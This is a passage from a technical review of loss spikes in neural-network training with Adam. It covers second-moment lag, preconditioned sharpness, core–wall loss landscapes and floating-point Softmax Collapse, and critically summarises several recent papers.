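$$L(\theta-\eta g) - L(\theta) \approx -\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g,$$

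which is positive when

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top H g}{\lVert g\rVert^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

This is the curvature along the gradient. It is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared gradient norm that lies along its eigenvector. A very sharp direction hardly affects this average if the gradient has almost no component there.

Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1.5 times the limit and holds 1% of the squared gradient, while every other direction has a curvature of 0.1 times the limit. The largest eigenvalue is already above the limit, but the curvature along the gradient is only 0.114 times the limit and the loss is still falling. The unstable component of the gradient doubles at each step while the rest shrinks by a fifth. After three steps, the unstable component makes up 71% of the squared gradient, the curvature along the gradient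 is above the limit, and the loss rises.

For Adam, Bai and colleagues replaced $H$ with the preconditioned Hessian and scaled it for momentum, so that the threshold is again $2/\eta$. This carries the idea over by analogy, because Adam doesn't step along the raw gradient. Without momentum its step is $-\eta P^{-1}g$, where $P$ is again the diagonal matrix of Adam's denominators, and the same expansion gives a slightly different condition:

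$$\eta\,\frac{g^\top P^{-1}HP^{-1}g}{g^\top P^{-1}g} > 2.$$

Fong and Yang multiply this quantity by $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ to allow for momentum and call the result the active curvature. It is a true weighted average of the eigenvalues scaled by the same factor, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Bai and colleagues' version lacks that guarantee because their preconditioned Hessian isn't symmetric.

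Fong and Yang also give an example in which the largest eigenvalue can be a very poor guide to whether a spike will occur. The model has two weights, and one starts exactly at its minimum. Its gradient is always zero, so its second moment decays and its preconditioned curvature can rise far above the limit and stay there. The loss doesn't spike, because there is no error in that direction to amplify.

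In their experiments, which included image classifiers and GPT-2 medium, the active curvature stayed near 2 whenever training ran at the stability limit, even where preconditioned sharpness was well above it. Successive gradients repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, and averaging the weights over several steps gave smoother and often lower loss curves. This fits the distinction Bai and colleagues draw between brief crossings of the limit and sustained ones, which produce spikes.

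### Tests in networks

Bai and colleagues tested the explanation on networks of increasing size. In all the runs below, beta1 was 0.9 and beta2 was 0.999.

| Network | Training data | Spikes examined |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, width 20 | 200 points on the curve $\sin x + \sin 4x$ | 7 |
| Two-layer, width 1,000 | 200 noisy points in 50 dimensions | 1 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 images of handwritten digits | 3 |
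| Convolutional, about 500,000 weights | 50 CIFAR-10 images | 3 |
| 8-layer transformer, about 10 million weights | 900,000 synthetic sequences | 7 |
| Language model, 187 million weights | 100 billion tokens of text | 1 |

In the smallest network, preconditioned sharpness was above the limit at ten time steps, but the loss spiked only when the curvature along the gradient was above it too. In the network of width 1,000, ordinary sharpness levelled off early, while preconditioned sharpness kept rising because $v_t$ was falling. Preconditioned sharpness passed the limit at epoch 179. The curvature along the gradient passed it at epoch 184, when the loss began to spike, and the loss was falling again by epoch 206. The curvature along Adam's update passed the limit only after the spike had begun, because $m_t$ takes time to follow the gradient.

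In these measurements, the loss surface did not become sharper before the spike, which counts against Li and colleagues' earlier hypothesis that spikes occur because the surface is more sharply curved where the loss is lower. The small convolutional network used squared error, which has no softmax, so rounding in the softmax can't explain its spikes. A ResNet18 trained on 1,000 images with squared error also spiked, although this architecture had not spiked in Liu and colleagues' cross-entropy experiments.

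Bai and colleagues trained the transformer with 10 million weights on batches of 2,048 sequences. Before each of its seven spikes, the second moments of the embedding and of the attention layers' value matrices shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly beta2. Random variation between batches also pushed the curvature along the gradient above the limit for isolated steps, without causing a spike. Bai and colleagues therefore took the lowest of the values for the previous, current and next steps. This sustained measure matched all seven spikes. Because it uses the next step, it confirms a spike slightly late instead of predicting it. They also designed the measure on this same run and report no comparable count for other runs.

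The evidence from the language model is thinner. Its loss spiked several times, despite gradient clipping and a learning rate that decayed after a warm-up. Bai and colleagues examined one of these spikes closely, between iterations 14,250 and 14,400. The curvature along the gradient passed the limit as expected, and beforehand the gradients in some layers had become unusually small, as Molybog and colleagues had also found. In their plain-language summary for ICML, Bai and colleagues extend the claim to "the massive neural networks powering today's advanced language models". But the largest model they tested was much smaller, and they say in the paper that such measurements are too computationally demanding for models with many more than 200 million weights.

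The theory is also limited because its stability limit treats $v_t$ as constant over a few steps. That is reasonable at a beta2 of 0.999, where $\sqrt{v_t}$ can fall by only 0.05% per step, but not at 0.5, where it can fall by 29%. Most of the curvature measurements come from runs that computed each gradient on the full training set, and *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) points out that findings about the stability limit hold mainly for full or very large batches. Bai and colleagues offer no proof for networks or for any loss with more than one dimension. They say that the shape of the loss and the lag in $v_t$ probably act together in large models.

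### Lowering beta2 and raising Adam's epsilon

If the lag causes spikes, a shorter average should reduce them. Bai and colleagues retrained the 10-million-weight transformer with beta2 at 0.9, which mitigated the spikes. In the language model, spikes became less frequent as they lowered beta2 from 0.999 to 0.9 and then to 0.85. A small network trained without momentum behaved like the parabola, with tall spikes at high beta2 and dense, small oscillations at low beta2.

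Lowering beta2 doesn't necessarily make a language model worse. Orvieto and Gower (*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, 2025) trained more than 1,300 language models and found that performance stayed close to the best when beta1 and beta2 were set equal.

Bai and colleagues also intervened during a run, raising Adam's epsilon to 0.1 at epoch 184, when the spike in the network of width 1,000 was about to begin. The spike disappeared. At the learning rate of 0.02, the larger epsilon capped the multiplier at 0.2. With beta1 at 0.9, training is then stable wherever the ordinary sharpness is below 190. Using the large epsilon from the start also reduced the spikes, as did keeping $v_t$ from falling below 0.01, which imposes the same cap. Both permanent changes could slow training.

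Changing epsilon only at the onset is a cleaner test than Thilak and colleagues' sweep, because everything before the spike stays identical. It shows that these spikes require a large multiplier, but not that the multiplier became large because $v_t$ lagged, since a high epsilon would also stop an instability with any other cause. The beta2 experiments test the lag more directly.

Bai and colleagues argue that Adam without any memory, with both betas at zero, can only oscillate. However, Thilak and colleagues had earlier reported slingshots at that setting on their synthetic data. The argument holds on a parabola, where a step of fixed size can raise the loss by only the same limited amount at any stage of training. It may fail if the loss becomes so steep around the minimum that an ordinary step can carry the parameters away from it, as happens with confident classifiers.

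### Which pairs of betas produce spikes

In *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (September 2026), Tang, Chen and Liu tested how well the parabola predicts how networks behave. They trained six small models with AdamW at many combinations of beta1 and beta2, and recorded whether large loss oscillations kept returning. Two of the models were one-layer transformers that learned division and addition modulo 53. The others were a character-level language model, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and a network that reconstructed images of handwritten digits. All six used cross-entropy or its two-class version.

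In each case a fairly sharp boundary separated the spiking runs from the rest. Tang and colleagues fitted it with

$$1-\beta_2 = C\,(1-\beta_1)^p$$

and found exponents $p$ between 0.75 and 1.05, so the boundary is close to a straight line. Runs with a larger beta2 than the boundary value spiked. On the parabola, the boundary was roughly cubic, with $p$ at 3.07 and $C$ at 15.6. This exponent hardly changed when they varied the curvature, the learning rate or Adam's epsilon, provided that epsilon stayed well below $\sqrt{v_t}$.

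At a beta1 of 0.9, the parabola's boundary lies at a beta2 of about 0.987, while the boundary for modular division, where $C$ is 2.21 and $p$ is 0.92, lies at about 0.73. Thilak and colleagues' division run used a beta1 of 0.9 and a beta2 of 0.98, and it showed recurring spikes. The boundary for modular division predicts these spikes, but the parabola's does not. The comparison is only approximate, because their run had a larger modulus, a second layer and no weight decay, whereas Tang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.5.

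By the same boundary, neither a beta2 of 0.95 nor setting the two betas equal is enough to prevent spikes. In contrast, Ma and colleagues found that similar betas made training smooth, but they used squared error. The six models were small, and most reached very low training loss. The exact position of the boundary may not apply to large language models, which don't fit their data that closely.

Each network map comes from a single random seed. On the parabola, Tang and colleagues discarded the first 125,000 of 250,000 steps and counted only crossings that recurred after that, so a run that spiked early could still count as free of spikes. This explains an apparent conflict with another 2026 result, in which Adam spiked on a parabola with beta2 at 0.93.

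### The loss at the size of a step

To explain why networks differ so much from a parabola, Tang and colleagues examined the shape of cross-entropy once a network is confident. The Hessian describes the loss only at an infinitesimal distance, whereas Adam takes steps of finite size.

Let $s$ be the distance moved in some fixed direction. Write $\gamma_{ij}$ for the margin between the correct class and wrong class $j$ on example $i$, and $a_{ij}$ for the rate at which this margin shrinks with $s$. When all the margins are large, the loss over $N$ examples is approximately

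$$L(s) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq y_i} e^{-\gamma_{ij}+a_{ij}s}.$$

The large margins make the loss tiny at $s=0$, and they flatten the curvature as well. But the rates $a_{ij}$ can be enormous, so a very small movement can undo this. Suppose that the rates, weighted by each term's contribution to the loss, follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $s=0$ is the minimum. Then

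$$\frac{L(s)-L(0)}{L(0)} = e^{(\sigma s)^2/2} - 1.$$

For small $s$ this is the parabola $(\sigma s)^2/2$, but farther out the parabola is a very poor approximation. The table gives the rise in loss as a multiple of the loss at the minimum. The last column is the local exponent, which would be 2 for a parabola and 4 for $s^4$.

| Distance $\sigma s$ | Rise according to the parabola | Actual rise | Local exponent |
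|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 89 | 9.1 |

Tang and colleagues call this a core–wall landscape. A quadratic core about $1/\sigma$ wide surrounds the minimum, and a steep wall surrounds the core. Beyond the wall, the loss grows more slowly again, because the exact cross-entropy of a badly wrong answer increases only in proportion to the margin.

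They measured such a shape in all six models just before spikes. In one modular-division run, with beta1 at 0.9 and beta2 at 0.999, the core extended about $7\times10^{-4}$ on either side of the minimum during a quiet period. A typical step in that direction was $5\times10^{-7}$, more than a thousand times shorter. By step 37,210 the loss had fallen to $9\times10^{-8}$. The core had shrunk to about $3\times10^{-6}$ and the typical step had grown to $6\times10^{-6}$, so a single step now reached the wall. Ten steps later the loss was about 2.

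The lag in $v_t$ still matters because it makes the steps grow, but Tang and colleagues add that the region in which a step is safe also shrinks. The shape of the loss can therefore contribute to a spike, although Bai and colleagues had shown that it isn't necessary for one. Measuring curvature at the minimum doesn't detect the shrinking region, because the measurement covers only the inside of the core.

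To connect the wall to the boundary between the betas, Tang and colleagues ran Adam on the one-dimensional loss $|x|^n$. For exponents $n$ above 2, spikes occurred in a wedge between two nearly straight lines:

$$\frac{2(n-2)}{n}\,(1-\beta_1) \;\le\; 1-\beta_2 \;\le\; \frac{12(n-2)}{3n-4}\,(1-\beta_1).$$

At $n=4$ and a beta1 of 0.9, for instance, Adam spikes when beta2 is roughly between 0.7 and 0.9. Above 0.9 it converges, even though $v_t$ lags more. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Near the minimum of $x^4$, the curvature vanishes as $x$ shrinks. The second moment decouples from the gradient as it does on a parabola, and the multiplier grows exponentially. But the curvature is multiplied by $\sqrt{\beta_2}$ at each step, so it shrinks as fast as $\sqrt{v_t}$, and the preconditioned sharpness settles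 at a constant value below the limit. Adam then converges exponentially fast, while gradient descent becomes very slow. Decoupling therefore leads to a spike only if the curvature doesn't shrink along with $v_t$.

Networks don't have this escape. Once the weights are inside the quadratic core, the curvature stops falling as they approach the minimum, and $v_t$ can catch up with it. According to Tang and colleagues, this is why networks show only the wedge's other boundary and keep spiking as beta2 approaches 1.

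For that remaining boundary, they used the measured steepness of the wall. The exponents ranged from 6.5 for the CIFAR-10 convolutional network to 10.9 for modular division, and the formula converts them to values of $C$ between 3.5 and 3.7. These values are about the right size. At a beta1 of 0.9, the estimate for modular division puts the boundary at a beta2 of 0.63, compared with 0.73 from the direct fit. However, the formula gives values between 3.4 and 4 for every exponent above 6, so it would have been about right for almost any steep wall. Tang and colleagues fitted the formula to their one-dimensional runs and say that it still lacks a theoretical explanation.

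Rounding could also have caused the spike in Tang and colleagues' modular-division run. Just before the spike, the margins averaged about 17, roughly where 32-bit arithmetic begins to round the loss on an example to zero. Rounding is less likely to explain the spikes in the character-level model, because they computed its loss in 64-bit arithmetic, which rounds the loss to zero only at margins near 37.

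## Rounding error in the cross-entropy loss, 2025 to 2026

When rounding sets the loss on a confidently classified example to zero, it also removes part of the gradient. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this failure Softmax Collapse and used it to explain why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that it also causes slingshots.

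### Softmax Collapse

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, or bits. The 32-bit format, fp32, can therefore represent $1.5\times10^{-8}$ very accurately, but adding it to 1 gives exactly 1.

Softmax involves an addition of this kind. To avoid overflow, standard code subtracts the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating. If the correct class has the largest logit, its exponential becomes 1 and the denominator becomes $1+S$, where $S$ is again the sum of $e^{-(z_y-z_k)}$ over the wrong classes. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* gives an example with three classes, the first of which is correct, and logits of 9, −9 and −9. Each wrong class contributes $e^{-18}$, so $S$ is $3.05\times10^{-8}$ and $1+S$ rounds to 1. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and the loss is exactly zero.

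| Gradient on the logit | Exact | Computed in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | $-3.05\times10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Each wrong class | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ | $1.52\times10^{-8}$ |
| Sum over the three classes | 0 | $3.05\times10^{-8}$ |

The wrong-class gradients stay nonzero because the code computes their exponentials separately and only divides them by the rounded denominator. With logits of 8, −8 and −8, $S$ is $2.25\times10^{-7}$ and the code stores $1+S$ as $1+2.38\times10^{-7}$. This makes the correct-class gradient wrong by about 6%, but not zero. Errors below the threshold can have either sign, whereas after collapse the gradients always sum to a positive number.

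Maaz (2026) derived the exact threshold for collapse in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. In a format with $b$ significant bits, the next number above 1 is $1+2^{1-b}$. Computers normally round to the nearest available number, so adding $S$ to 1 has no effect if $S$ is smaller than $2^{-b}$, half the gap between 1 and that next number. Collapse therefore begins when $-\ln S$ exceeds $b\ln 2$.

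| Format | Significant bits | Largest $S$ that vanishes | Threshold for $-\ln S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training | 8 | $3.9\times10^{-3}$ | 5.5 |
| fp32 | 24 | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ | 16.6 |
| fp64 | 53 | $1.1\times10^{-16}$ | 36.7 |

In bf16, the correct-class gradient can become zero while the network still gives the wrong classes almost 0.4% of the probability. Maaz checked the fp64 threshold by running random inputs through PyTorch, and found a failure with two logits 37 apart, just past the threshold.

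Liu and colleagues put the fp32 threshold at $23\ln 2$, or 15.9, but the correct value is $24\ln 2$, or 16.6. They follow Prieto and colleagues, who wrote that adding anything smaller than $2^{-23}$, the gap between 1 and the next fp32 number, leaves 1 unchanged. That would be true if the computer cut off the extra digits. With rounding to the nearest number, the sum rounds up if the added amount is between half the gap and the full gap.

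The two papers also measure the margin differently. Liu and colleagues use $\gamma$, the correct logit minus the largest incorrect one, whereas $-\ln S$ takes all the incorrect logits into account. The measures are equal when there are two classes, but with $K$ classes $\gamma$ can be larger by up to $\ln(K-1)$. In modular division with 97 answers, fp32 collapse can therefore start at any $\gamma$ between 16.6 and 21.2, depending on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the wrong answers.

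Prieto and colleagues measured how many training examples had collapsed at each step. They trained a small fully connected network on addition modulo 113, without weight decay and with the full training set in every batch. Collapse came earlier in fp32 than in fp64, and earlier with less training data, which is easier to memorize. It also occurred under plain gradient descent with a learning rate that grew as the gradient shrank, so it doesn't require Adam.

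The network reaches such large margins because its updates increasingly just scale up the existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights rose to 0.9. Prieto and colleagues left open whether collapse causes slingshots, but they guessed that the missing gradients let Adam's second moments shrink until a large update ends the collapse.

### How the mean weight and mean feature grow

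Liu and colleagues focused on the gradients that remain. Let $h$ be the feature vector that enters the last layer, and let $W_k$ be the weights that turn it into the logit for class $k$. The gradient of the loss on $W_k$ is $(p_k-y_k)h$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The probabilities and the labels both add up to 1, so in exact arithmetic the gradients cancel across classes:

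$$\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,h = 0.$$

Gradient descent therefore never changes the mean classifier weight, $W_G = \frac1K\sum_k W_k$. Softmax Collapse removes the correct class's term, and the sum becomes $\rho h$, where $\rho$ is the residual probability. If every example has collapsed and the classes are balanced, one step of gradient descent changes the mean weight by

$$\Delta W_G = -\frac{\eta\rho}{K}\,\mu_G,$$

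where $\mu_G$ is the mean feature vector over the training set.

The features receive a similar push. The gradient on $h$ is $\sum_k(p_k-y_k)W_k$, and any component that all the $W_k$ share normally cancels out of it. After collapse, a term $\rho W_G$ remains. If the features can move freely down this gradient, then

$$\Delta\mu_G = -\eta\rho\,W_G.$$

Each mean now pushes the other in the direction opposite to itself. To see what happens over many steps, combine the two equations:

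$$\left(\mu_G-\sqrt K\,W_G\right)_{t+1} = \left(1+\frac{\eta\rho}{\sqrt K}\right)\left(\mu_G-\sqrt K\,W_G\right)_t.$$

This combination grows by a fixed factor per step, while $\mu_G+\sqrt K\,W_G$ shrinks because each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\rho/\sqrt K$. Eventually $\mu_G$ is close to $-\sqrt K\,W_G$, so the two vectors point in opposite directions and both grow exponentially. The process can start from a mean weight of zero, because ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) give the features a positive mean. Liu and colleagues call this process Numerical Feature Inflation.

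Their measurements fit this prediction. The mean feature grew slowly until most examples had collapsed, then grew rapidly, and its cosine similarity with the mean weight approached −1. The two means then added a large negative number to every logit, so even the correct logits became strongly negative.

Liu and colleagues write in their conference abstract that they prove slingshots result from limited precision. The theorem proves less than that. It shows that the means grow under the following assumptions:

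- Every example has collapsed, the classes are balanced, and the residual probability changes much more slowly than the means.
- The network is close to neural collapse, a state in which all examples of a class have nearly the same features and the class means, measured from their common centre, are equally long and equally far apart.
- The mean classifier weight is perpendicular to the differences between the classes' weights.
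- The features respond to their gradients as if they were free parameters. In a real network, they change only through the lower layers' weights.
- The optimizer is gradient descent.

The assumption about the optimizer mainly affects how fast the means grow. With ten classes, a learning rate of 0.001 and a residual probability of $6\times10^{-8}$, they take 50 billion steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. With Adam's largest multiplier, $10^5$, in place of the learning rate, the same growth takes about 530 steps. Adam's updates are roughly proportional to the gradients only when the gradients are below Adam's epsilon, and they were just before the spikes. The proof can therefore describe Adam approximately, and it explains why ordinary gradient descent shows no slingshots even if its examples collapse.

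One half of the feedback loop, the drift of the mean classifier weight, can also occur without rounding. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that Adam divides each class's gradient by a different $\sqrt{v_t}$, so its updates need not cancel even when the gradients do. In exact arithmetic, the drift adds the same amount to every logit, which changes neither the probabilities nor the gradient on the features. The other half of the loop, in which the mean weight pushes the features, therefore requires rounding.

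### From growing features to a spike

Growth alone doesn't raise the loss, so Liu and colleagues explain the spike with a further argument that the theorem doesn't cover. Examples near a decision boundary have more residual probability, so their features move faster in the common direction. Eventually, features differ as much within a class as between classes. Some margins then fall back below the threshold, and the correct-class gradient suddenly returns. Because $v_t$ has decayed in the meantime, much as it does during the decoupling that Bai and colleagues described, Adam takes an unusually large step.

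To estimate this step, Liu and colleagues used beta1 at 0.9, beta2 at 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.001. They took an average gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$ before the spike and a returning gradient of $1.19\times10^{-7}$. The two moments are then

$$m_t = 0.9\,(3\times10^{-9}) + 0.1\,(1.19\times10^{-7}) = 1.46\times10^{-8},$$

$$\sqrt{v_t} = \sqrt{0.95\,(3\times10^{-9})^2 + 0.05\,(1.19\times10^{-7})^2} = 2.7\times10^{-8},$$

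and the step is

$$0.001\times\frac{1.46\times10^{-8}}{2.7\times10^{-8}+10^{-8}} \approx 4\times10^{-4}.$$

The paper's formula has Adam's epsilon inside the square root, which would give about $1.5\times10^{-7}$. The result of $4\times10^{-4}$ requires epsilon outside the root, as in the standard algorithm, so the formula evidently contains a mistake.

The measured updates in the last layer agree well with this result. At the spike, they formed two sharp peaks near $+4\times10^{-4}$ and $-4\times10^{-4}$. But this agreement is only weak evidence about where the returning gradient came from, because at these betas almost any gradient well above Adam's epsilon that returns after a quiet period produces a first step of about 0.45 learning rates. A gradient at the corrected threshold of $6\times10^{-8}$ gives a step of $3.7\times10^{-4}$, and a gradient of $10^{-6}$ gives $4.4\times10^{-4}$.

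The same formula does badly on the step before the spike. A steady gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$ gives

$$0.001\times\frac{3\times10^{-9}}{3\times10^{-9}+10^{-8}} \approx 2.3\times10^{-4},$$

whereas the measured updates averaged about $10^{-5}$. By this calculation the step should not even have doubled at the spike, but it grew roughly 40-fold. One possible reason is that $3\times10^{-9}$ is an average signal over examples, and contributions from different examples may largely cancel on any particular weight. The gradients on a weight might also alternate in sign, which would reduce $m_t$ but not $v_t$. Neither possibility changes the estimate for the spike much, but the estimate doesn't explain why the updates were so small beforehand.

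It is also unclear from the estimate how the step does so much damage. Liu and colleagues report that the feature vector's norm grew to about 100. With 512 features, as in their fully connected network, moving every last-layer weight by $4\times10^{-4}$ can change a logit by at most 0.9, so a margin can shrink by at most 1.8 if two logits move in opposite directions. That is far too little to make a network with margins near 16 guess at random. Changes in the lower layers must therefore cause most of the damage, unless it builds up over several steps.

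This explanation can work without a lagging second moment, although the lag makes the step larger. With both betas at zero, a returning gradient of $1.19\times10^{-7}$ would move a weight by 0.92 times the learning rate, compared with 0.23 times before. This may account for the slingshots that Thilak and colleagues saw at that setting. The proof relies on ReLU features, so it doesn't directly cover the slingshots in their linear network.

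### Removing the rounding error

The interventions are better evidence than the step estimate. Liu and colleagues changed one part of training at a time, mostly in networks trained on modular division or CIFAR-10 with Adam and no weight decay.

| Change | Effect on the late spikes |
|---|---|
| Whole run in fp64 | No spikes |
| Only the loss in fp64, weights still in fp32 | No spikes |
| All logits kept within 100 of the largest | Spikes remain |
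| Logit gradients forced to sum to zero | No spikes |
| Layer normalization before the classifier | Spikes come earlier |
| Batch normalization before the classifier | No spikes |
| Batch normalization only in earlier layers | Spikes remain |
| Bias terms in the classifier | Spikes come earlier |
| Adam's epsilon at $10^{-6}$ | Fewer spikes |
| Adam's epsilon at $10^{-5}$ | No spikes |

Computing only the loss in fp64 is the most informative change because it leaves the optimizer and its settings alone and restores the correct gradient instead of suppressing it. Nanda and Lieberum had seen spikes appear when they lowered the precision of the loss. Limiting the logit differences to 100 rules out underflow, because in fp32 a wrong class's exponential becomes too small to represent only when its logit is at least about 103 below the largest.

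Liu and colleagues forced the gradients to sum to zero by subtracting their average from each one. In the three-class example, the correct-class gradient becomes $-1.02\times10^{-8}$ and each wrong-class gradient becomes $5.1\times10^{-9}$, only a third of their exact values. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* points out that with $K$ classes, the correct class gets back only $1/K$ of its exact gradient. The spikes disappear even though most of that gradient is still missing, which suggests that the nonzero sum causes them. But subtracting the average can also make the late steps smaller, which could delay spikes by itself. Computing the loss in fp64 avoids this problem.

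The effect of normalization depends on whether it removes the mean feature, $\mu_G$. Batch normalization subtracts each feature's average over the batch, which removes $\mu_G$ if it comes directly before the classifier. Thilak and colleagues placed it earlier in the network, where a later ReLU can create a new mean. Layer normalization rescales each example separately, so the examples can still drift in a common direction. Liu and colleagues think layer normalization makes the spikes come earlier because it keeps the features short, so a small change in angle can push a margin back below the threshold.

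Liu and colleagues ran gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^5$, and the loss spiked but never recovered. The spike shows that the large multiplier needn't come from a lagging average. At that rate, a returning gradient of $1.19\times10^{-7}$ moves a weight by about 0.012, some 30 times Adam's estimated step. Adam's second moment rises after the spike and reduces the following steps to a manageable size, whereas gradient descent keeps the same learning rate.

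In the step estimate, raising Adam's epsilon to $10^{-6}$ reduces the step from $4\times10^{-4}$ to $1.4\times10^{-5}$, and $10^{-5}$ reduces it to $1.5\times10^{-6}$. With weight decay, epsilon also affects whether the network reaches the threshold in the first place. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* considers a weight $\theta$ at which AdamW's step and a weight decay of strength $\lambda$ balance:

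$$\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon} = \lambda|\theta|.$$

When the gradient is much smaller than epsilon, Adam's update balances weight decay at $|g| \approx \epsilon\lambda|\theta|$. Gradients shrink as $\exp(-\gamma)$, so the margin settles near $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, apart from a constant. This value is 18.4 at the default epsilon, just above the fp32 threshold of 16.6, and 16.1 at an epsilon of $10^{-7}$, just below it. Without weight decay, the margin keeps growing, which is consistent with the spikes that remained at an epsilon of $10^{-6}$.

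### Why some networks don't spike

Liu and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each, and the loss spiked in all 20 runs. They also found spikes on training sets of 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images, provided that each gradient used the full set, so slingshots are not limited to tiny datasets.

ResNet18 was the exception. Its residual probability kept falling quickly, whereas in the other networks it fell slowly or levelled off before a spike. The growth rate is proportional to the residual probability $\rho$, so if $\rho$ falls as $1/t$, the product of the growth factors increases only as a power of $t$ instead of exponentially. The explanation is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues proposed it after seeing the exception and didn't test it by slowing the fall in ResNet18 to see whether spikes would appear.

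Depth may also matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that shallow networks can't move their features freely enough, and they cite Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers, many of which had no slingshots. But a simpler explanation is that the code for those networks normally computed the loss at higher precision.

Smaller learning rates made spikes more likely across a range from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. Liu and colleagues attribute this to random noise from larger steps, which they think keeps the network out of sharp minima. This explanation is hard to apply to full-batch training, which has no sampling noise. The rounding theory doesn't obviously predict the result either, since a larger learning rate should speed up the feedback loop.

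### Small batches and language models

Rounding can distort training without causing a loss spike. In a convolutional network trained on batches of 256 images, about half of the examples had collapsed after a million steps, but the loss never spiked because the remaining examples still provided correct-class gradients, which kept $v_t$ from decaying too far. The collapsed examples still pushed the means apart, and the mean feature and the logits grew rapidly late in training. This growth slowed considerably when Liu and colleagues removed either the mean classifier weight or the mean feature.

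They also trained a language model with 110 million weights on web text. In each step of about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 4,000 had a loss of exactly zero. Many were easy to predict from standard phrases, such as the "org" in "example.org". But computing the loss in fp64 instead of fp32 made the logits grow more, to a mean of 498 after 100,000 steps, compared with 183 in fp32.

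This is the opposite of what happened in the image and arithmetic networks, so Numerical Feature Inflation can't be the main cause of logit growth here. Liu and colleagues attribute the growth to the uneven frequency of words. Frequent tokens give the classifier a large mean weight even without rounding, and the features then grow in the same direction as that mean. Softmax Collapse pushes the features and the mean weight in opposite directions, so it may partly restrain the growth.

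Chen and colleagues found another way for rounding to destabilize language models. In what they call time-bomb spikes, the loss starts to rise late in a long run and never recovers. In a model with 28 million weights, lowering the precision of the last layer made the failure come earlier, while computing that layer in fp32 prevented it for the whole run. The logits grew in fp32 too, but without visible harm.

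In these runs the error is in the logits. With 8 significant bits, bf16 can distinguish values about 0.03 apart when a logit is near 5, but only whole numbers between 128 and 256. Adding the same large number to every logit should not change the probabilities, but in bf16 it rounds away the small differences between logits that determine them. Chen and colleagues measured this error by comparing bf16 logits with fp32 logits computed from the same features, and found that it grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Training only the last layer with gradient descent and momentum kept both the logits and the error nearly constant.

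The loss doesn't recover from these failures, so they aren't slingshots. Chen and colleagues also saw fast spikes that did recover, and giving the normalization layers adjustable scales largely eliminated them. According to both language-model studies, logits can grow without rounding error, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that rounding error can turn that growth into a failure.

### Separating early and late spikes

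Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that slingshots can't be ordinary instabilities. They prove that under cross-entropy the sharpness goes to zero as the network's predictions approach the labels, provided the network's derivatives stay bounded. The curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is at most $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which goes to zero as one probability approaches 1. They conclude that the sharpness late in training is far below the stability limit of $2/\eta$.

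That conclusion doesn't follow for Adam, whose stability depends on preconditioned sharpness. Consider a single training example with two classes, and let $a_i$ be the derivative of the margin with respect to weight $i$. At large margins, the gradient on that weight has size $\rho|a_i|$, and the Hessian has entries of about $\rho a_i a_j$ if one ignores the curvature of the network itself. If $\sqrt{v_t}$ keeps up with the gradient and Adam's epsilon is negligible, the preconditioned sharpness is

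$$\sum_i \frac{\rho a_i^2}{\rho|a_i|} = \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The residual probability cancels, so preconditioned sharpness doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident, and it can exceed the limit if there are many weights or the derivatives are large. Preconditioned sharpness vanishes only once the gradients are far below Adam's epsilon, because the denominator then stops shrinking. At the average gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$ from the step estimate, epsilon reduces it only about fourfold.

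The proof also conflicts somewhat with the rest of their theory. It assumes bounded derivatives, but the derivative of a logit with respect to a last-layer weight is a feature, and Numerical Feature Inflation makes the features grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues mention that Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, but they report measurements of only the ordinary Hessian.

Their experiment with a narrow network (hidden width 20) is much stronger evidence. In fp32, the loss spiked both early and late in training. In fp64, only the early spikes remained. The sharpness was still large during the early spikes, as one would expect of an ordinary instability. This comparison doesn't depend on any theory about late curvature, and it shows that two kinds of spike can occur in the same run.

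Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence, also separates the two kinds of spike. Liu and colleagues found that it removed the rounding-driven spikes but introduced others that didn't depend on precision. With ten classes and a target of 0.9 for the correct class, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ settles at about 0.19 instead of falling toward zero. The loss therefore stays curved at the end of training, and the network can still reach the stability limit.

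In fp64, once the margin passes about 18, the gradients fall below the default epsilon, so the network also takes smaller steps and its preconditioned sharpness declines. It may therefore never reach the fp64 threshold, a margin of 36.7. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* tested this with weight decay by lowering epsilon to $10^{-16}$, which allows margins of about 36.8. The standard loss then failed in fp64 too, close to that threshold. An instability that depended only on the shape of the loss should not move from a margin of 16.6 to 36.7 when the number format changes.

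Rounding is only one way a gradient can vanish and return. The gradient also vanished and returned in the hinge-loss slingshots, which involved no softmax, so a late spike under another loss needs a separate test.

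## What happens to generalization when the spikes are removed

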